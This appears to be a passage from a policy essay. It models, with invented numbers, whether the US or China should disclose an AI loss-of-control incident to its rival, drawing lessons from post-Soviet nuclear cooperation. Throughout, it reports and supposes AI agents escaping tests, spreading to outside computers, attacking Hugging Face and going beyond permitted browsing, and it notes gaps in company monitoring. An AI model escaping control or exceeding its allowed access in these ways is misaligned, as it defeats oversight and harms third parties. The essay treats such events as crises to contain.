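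*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further problem that better defences may make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is better to plan for sabotage.

The theory predicts how states would respond to a rival's project that might soon produce superintelligence, a situation no state has faced. China's known response to the American accidents of 2026 was a public warning and a new safety framework, which is much milder than sabotage. Fear of sabotage should therefore matter a lot to a government that has lost control of its most advanced project, and much less to one reporting that some agents browsed websites they shouldn't have.

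### How soon would the rival find out anyway?

A rival is unlikely to hear quickly about a failure inside a laboratory, because the company that runs the agents also keeps the records. Even the company may be unable to say how often its agents have misbehaved. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI agents, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of four incidents.

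Agents that reach the internet leave traces on computers the company does not control. The research group Transluce collected public traces and found agent activity from March, and possibly from the previous November. Before that, the earliest known activity was from May. So k, the chance that the rival already knows, should be low for a contained failure and high for one that has spread. But the rival may know about the damage without knowing who caused it, as Hugging Face did in July.

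Waiting also raises k. Detailed accounts of the July attack were public less than seven weeks after it began. If the US government had wanted something from China in return for that information, it would have had to ask before they were published.

### Time, ownership and proof

Russia and the United States spent five years arguing about access to warhead storage sites, but two governments facing a spreading AI failure might have only hours. Gruetzemacher warns that some failures could happen too fast for people to make decisions, in which case only automatic defences would help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues instead that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over economic and social decisions. A gradual failure would leave time to talk, but it might also leave no obvious moment to send a warning. Officials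 would be watching a trend, and reporting one that may turn out to be nothing is embarrassing.

Ownership is a bigger difference. Ministries ran Russia's nuclear sites, and the prime minister could overrule them. Private companies run the leading AI models, so a government may be the last to know about a problem. California requires developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company took the full 15 days to report an attack like the three-day one on Hugging Face, the attack would be long over, and the report would still have to get from California to Washington.

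Companies also have their own reasons to keep quiet. A company that admits losing control of a system may lose customers and face investigations, while most of the benefit from foreign help goes to everyone else. But a company may also publish what happened even if its government does not want the rival to know. Russia's secrecy laws gave the state far more control over what outsiders heard.

The owner of an escaped model can't prove that it has found every copy, and neither can a rival that offers to help look. An American auditor could look at a photograph of a new fence and be fairly sure that the fence existed, but a photograph of an empty server shows only that one copy of a model is gone. Russia's uncounted plutonium is a closer comparison, because a plant that didn't know how much it had made couldn't prove that none was missing.

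Critics distrust comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons partly because of these differences. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful when it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Used this way, the Russian program suggests that money and inspections, the core of the American offer, would do little to help a state that had lost control of an AI system.

### Two failures in invented numbers

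The numbers below are again invented and use the same arbitrary units as the Russian example. They compare a contained failure, in which agents break out of a test but stay on the company's own computers, with one in which the agents have already reached computers in the rival's country.

| Term | Contained | Spreading abroad |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance of disaster without help | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| q′, chance of disaster with help | 0.04 | 0.04 |
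| L, cost of the disaster | 100 | 100 |
| T, other value of the aid | 0 | 0 |
| k, chance the rival knows already | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| e, chance of exploitation | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| X, loss from exploitation | 50 | 50 |
| S, political cost | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Gain from disclosure** | **1** | **1** |
| **Cost of disclosure** | **10** | **0.75** |

In the contained case, the expected benefit of the rival's help is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Telling the rival brings an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 from exploitation and a loss of 2 from embarrassment, or 10 in total, so the state should conceal the failure. This holds even if the rival's help would remove the danger completely, because the benefit would then be only 5.

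In the spreading case, the gain is the same but the expected loss from telling is only 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the state should tell its rival. The rival probably knows already, and an admission harms the state less when the news is coming out anyway. The rival also has its own computers to protect, which gives it a reason to stop the agents before it considers exploiting them.

All three changes are needed to reverse the decision. Raising k to 0.9 in the contained case lowers the cost from 10 to 3. Lowering e to 0.05 as well brings it to 2.25, and the smaller political cost then takes it below 1. If the rival is angry enough that e stays at 0.2, the cost in the spreading case is 1.5, so the state should keep quiet.

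That result is fragile partly because the table understates the rival's help. It uses the same reduction in risk for both cases, although a rival can do far more about copies on its own territory. If the rival's help cut the chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.2, the gain would be 10, and the state should tell the rival even if e and S were as high as in the contained case.

The table also leaves out the danger of retaliation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival takes the attack for a deliberate one and does 30 units of harm in return. An early warning that halved that chance would be worth another 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units. The total gain would then be 2.5, more than the state would lose by telling even an angry rival. A contained failure has no victim abroad, so nobody would retaliate.

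The rival should help if (q − q′)M − C − H > G, where G is what it could gain by exploiting the failure instead. Suppose it would lose 100 in a disaster, its help makes disaster one percentage point less likely, and its losses from helping, including any exposure of its own secrets, total 0.5. It then gains 0.5 by helping. If the failure is contained, it could gain perhaps 5 by stealing the model or overtaking the project, so it should do that instead. Once the agents are on its own computers, the owner's warning adds less to what it can exploit, and G might fall to 0.25, so it should help. But it could also do both, by blocking the agents on most of its computers while studying them on one.

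### Do rivals share an interest in control?

The condition leaves out one benefit that Russia could not have expected, since admitting that it guarded plutonium badly did not make American plutonium any safer. A Chinese company that learns how an American model escaped may prevent its own from escaping, and this would also protect America, where an escaped Chinese model could do harm. Suppose a warning lowered the chance of disaster in the rival's laboratories from 0.05 to 0.03, and that such a disaster would also mean a loss of 100 for the owner. The gain from warning the rival would then rise by 2. In the contained case the total gain would be 3, still much less than the 10 the owner would lose by telling.

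Still, this shared danger is the best argument for talking. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out before the Beijing summit that someone can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether an American or a Chinese company built it. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China that spring, where they made the American case about loss of control as private researchers. They argue that both countries share an interest in avoiding it.

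China's leaders had already shown some interest in preparing for AI emergencies. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). He was speaking to his own officials, so this is better evidence of concern than a diplomat's speech. But he was calling for domestic systems, which would not commit China to warning other states.

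The Carnegie Endowment also accepts that scepticism about official talks is appropriate. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have produced about as much as the current relationship allows. The shared interest also weakens when one side thinks it is winning, because a government that expects to lead may see every safety lesson it shares as help for its competitor. Hatz summarises research suggesting that safety work can also raise the danger by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner.

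Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different information. The rivals share an interest in stopping agents that are loose on the internet, but they compete over how to build the most capable ones. Officials can cooperate as long as they can warn each other about escaped agents without explaining how to build them.

### Which devices from the Russian program could carry over?

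Russian officers asked for fences without saying where they would put them. A government could similarly tell its rival which systems the agents were attacking, which addresses they used and how to block them, without saying how the company trained the model or how the agents escaped. In the spreading example, telling the rival these effects loses the state 0.75. The causes are still secret, so k and e are the same as in the contained case, and revealing the causes too would add 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 to the loss. The state should therefore tell its rival only the effects.

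A state that reports what the agents did but not why still gives something away, because an expert can guess something about the model from the agents' behavior. But the victims have already seen that behavior. The bigger drawback of withholding the cause is that the rival can't check whether its own systems have the same fault. This drawback is temporary, because the cause becomes safer to reveal once the company has fixed the flaw.

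The camera in a locked box let Americans see a fence without seeing the site. In an AI incident, the rival can check much of a warning by searching its own records for the addresses the warning lists. The owner could also send a digital fingerprint of the company's logs on the first day and the logs months later. Changing the logs would change the fingerprint, so the rival could tell whether anyone had rewritten them in the meantime. It could not tell whether the company had left something out before the fingerprint was made.

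Letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre would be much harder. Bucknall and colleagues note that the inspectors might learn which security systems protect it. They also worry that a rival could hide a back door in jointly built verification tools, the same problem of trust as with the computer proposed for Mayak. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

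*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies partly on each state's ability to monitor the others from outside. Its parties would promise not to deliberately conceal activity from each other's own means of verification, and would allow inspections of suspected sites on credible information. It also protects whistleblowers, who might learn of a contained failure long before any foreign government did. The draft is far more ambitious than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed, and a state that had just lost control of a model would be the least willing to admit inspectors.

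American and Russian weapons scientists already knew each other when they got permission to work on security. In an AI emergency, waiting for permission could take all the time available. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends that institutions agree on crisis procedures in advance so that they can act without waiting for governments to negotiate. For the AI channel, that would mean naming the people who send and receive alerts and authorising them to send a basic warning without asking their leaders first. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

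Such contacts can also come under suspicion, as the exchanges with China's weapons laboratories did after the Cox Report. AI specialists who share technical details with foreign counterparts run a similar risk. A written list of permitted subjects would give them some protection.

Russia began with railcars, a less sensitive matter than the storage site it opened years later. The United States and China could likewise begin with incidents that companies have already made public, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the wandering agents at Tencent. They would give away almost nothing, and each could see whether the other answered promptly and avoided using the exchange for propaganda. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that discussing how each country sees the risks was "the low-hanging fruit". Bucknall and colleagues propose agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, which would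 also settle what belongs in an alert.

But nobody can choose the order of AI accidents the way Russia could choose which sites to open first. The first serious loss of control could come while the two governments were still practising on old cases.

**A promise about blame.** The 1992 umbrella agreement protected the Americans from claims if something went wrong while they were helping. In an AI incident, the state asking for help would need the protection, because by warning its rival it would also be admitting that its agents had attacked someone. The two governments could agree not to treat an alert sent within, say, a day of discovery as an admission of a deliberate attack. The promise would be weak, because neither government would give up its right to respond to a deliberate attack. But it could lower S and make retaliation less likely, and these terms determine the result in the spreading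 case when the rival is angry.
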